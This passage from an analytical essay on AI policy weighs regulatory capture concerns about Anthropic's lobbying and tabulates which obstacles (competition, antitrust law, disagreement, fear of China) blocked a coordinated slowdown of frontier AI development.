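The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is a typical case of regulatory capture, which usually happens slowly and in private, because the debate about AI is public. But the debate has not been entirely open. In October, someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The dispute was partly over whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now says states should be free to go further.

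Some people who distrust Amodei are still open to regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but does not want the head of a company that is winning the race to decide how fast the race should go. Congress could act on this view by adopting much of Amodei's plan without giving his company a part in running it.

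A rule can also serve a company's interests and still reduce a danger that everyone faces. DuPont supported limits on ozone-depleting gases when it had substitutes to sell, and the limits worked. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who gains from each rule, but it does not show that developers can safely continue at their present speed.

### Which obstacles blocked which steps?

The table names the obstacle that best fits each failure, and the main alternative.

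| What did not happen | Likeliest obstacle | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access for evaluators | Multi-factor competition, since companies want to protect their methods | The practical burden of giving outsiders access |
| An agreement between companies on pace | Legal barrier | Plain disagreement, since Musk did not expect research to slow |
| A broad antitrust exemption | Plain disagreement about whom it would help | Distrust of the companies' motives |
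| A speed limit in the White House accord | Plain disagreement, since Trump and some signatories opposed one | Fear of losing ground to China |
| A US–China commitment to slow down | Plain disagreement about the danger and about chip controls | Fear of stopping alone, or too little time to negotiate |
| A number for a capability limit | Negotiation cost | Nobody knows where the danger begins |
| A voluntary wait of 60 to 90 days | Fear of stopping alone | Anthropic may consider 14 days enough for now |

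The evidence is weakest on why the companies did not agree on a pace among themselves. They had both legal and commercial reasons to avoid the subject, and either would have kept them silent. Google's releases are equally hard to interpret. Hassabis may have been waiting for a rule that bound everyone, or the company may never have intended to slow down.

The Banks–Schiff exemption would not show whether the law is the main obstacle to a slowdown, because it covers warnings about danger but not plans about how fast to develop AI. A broad exemption, or a court ruling that companies may agree on a waiting period, would be a better test. If the companies still made no agreement after such a change, the law would not have been the main obstacle.

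A compulsory wait would remove both the legal risk and most of the fear of waiting alone, at least among American developers. Companies that wanted to slow down together would then have little reason to resist it. If companies lobbied for a shorter wait or broader exceptions, that would suggest they had been less willing to slow down than they said, or that they feared China more than each other.
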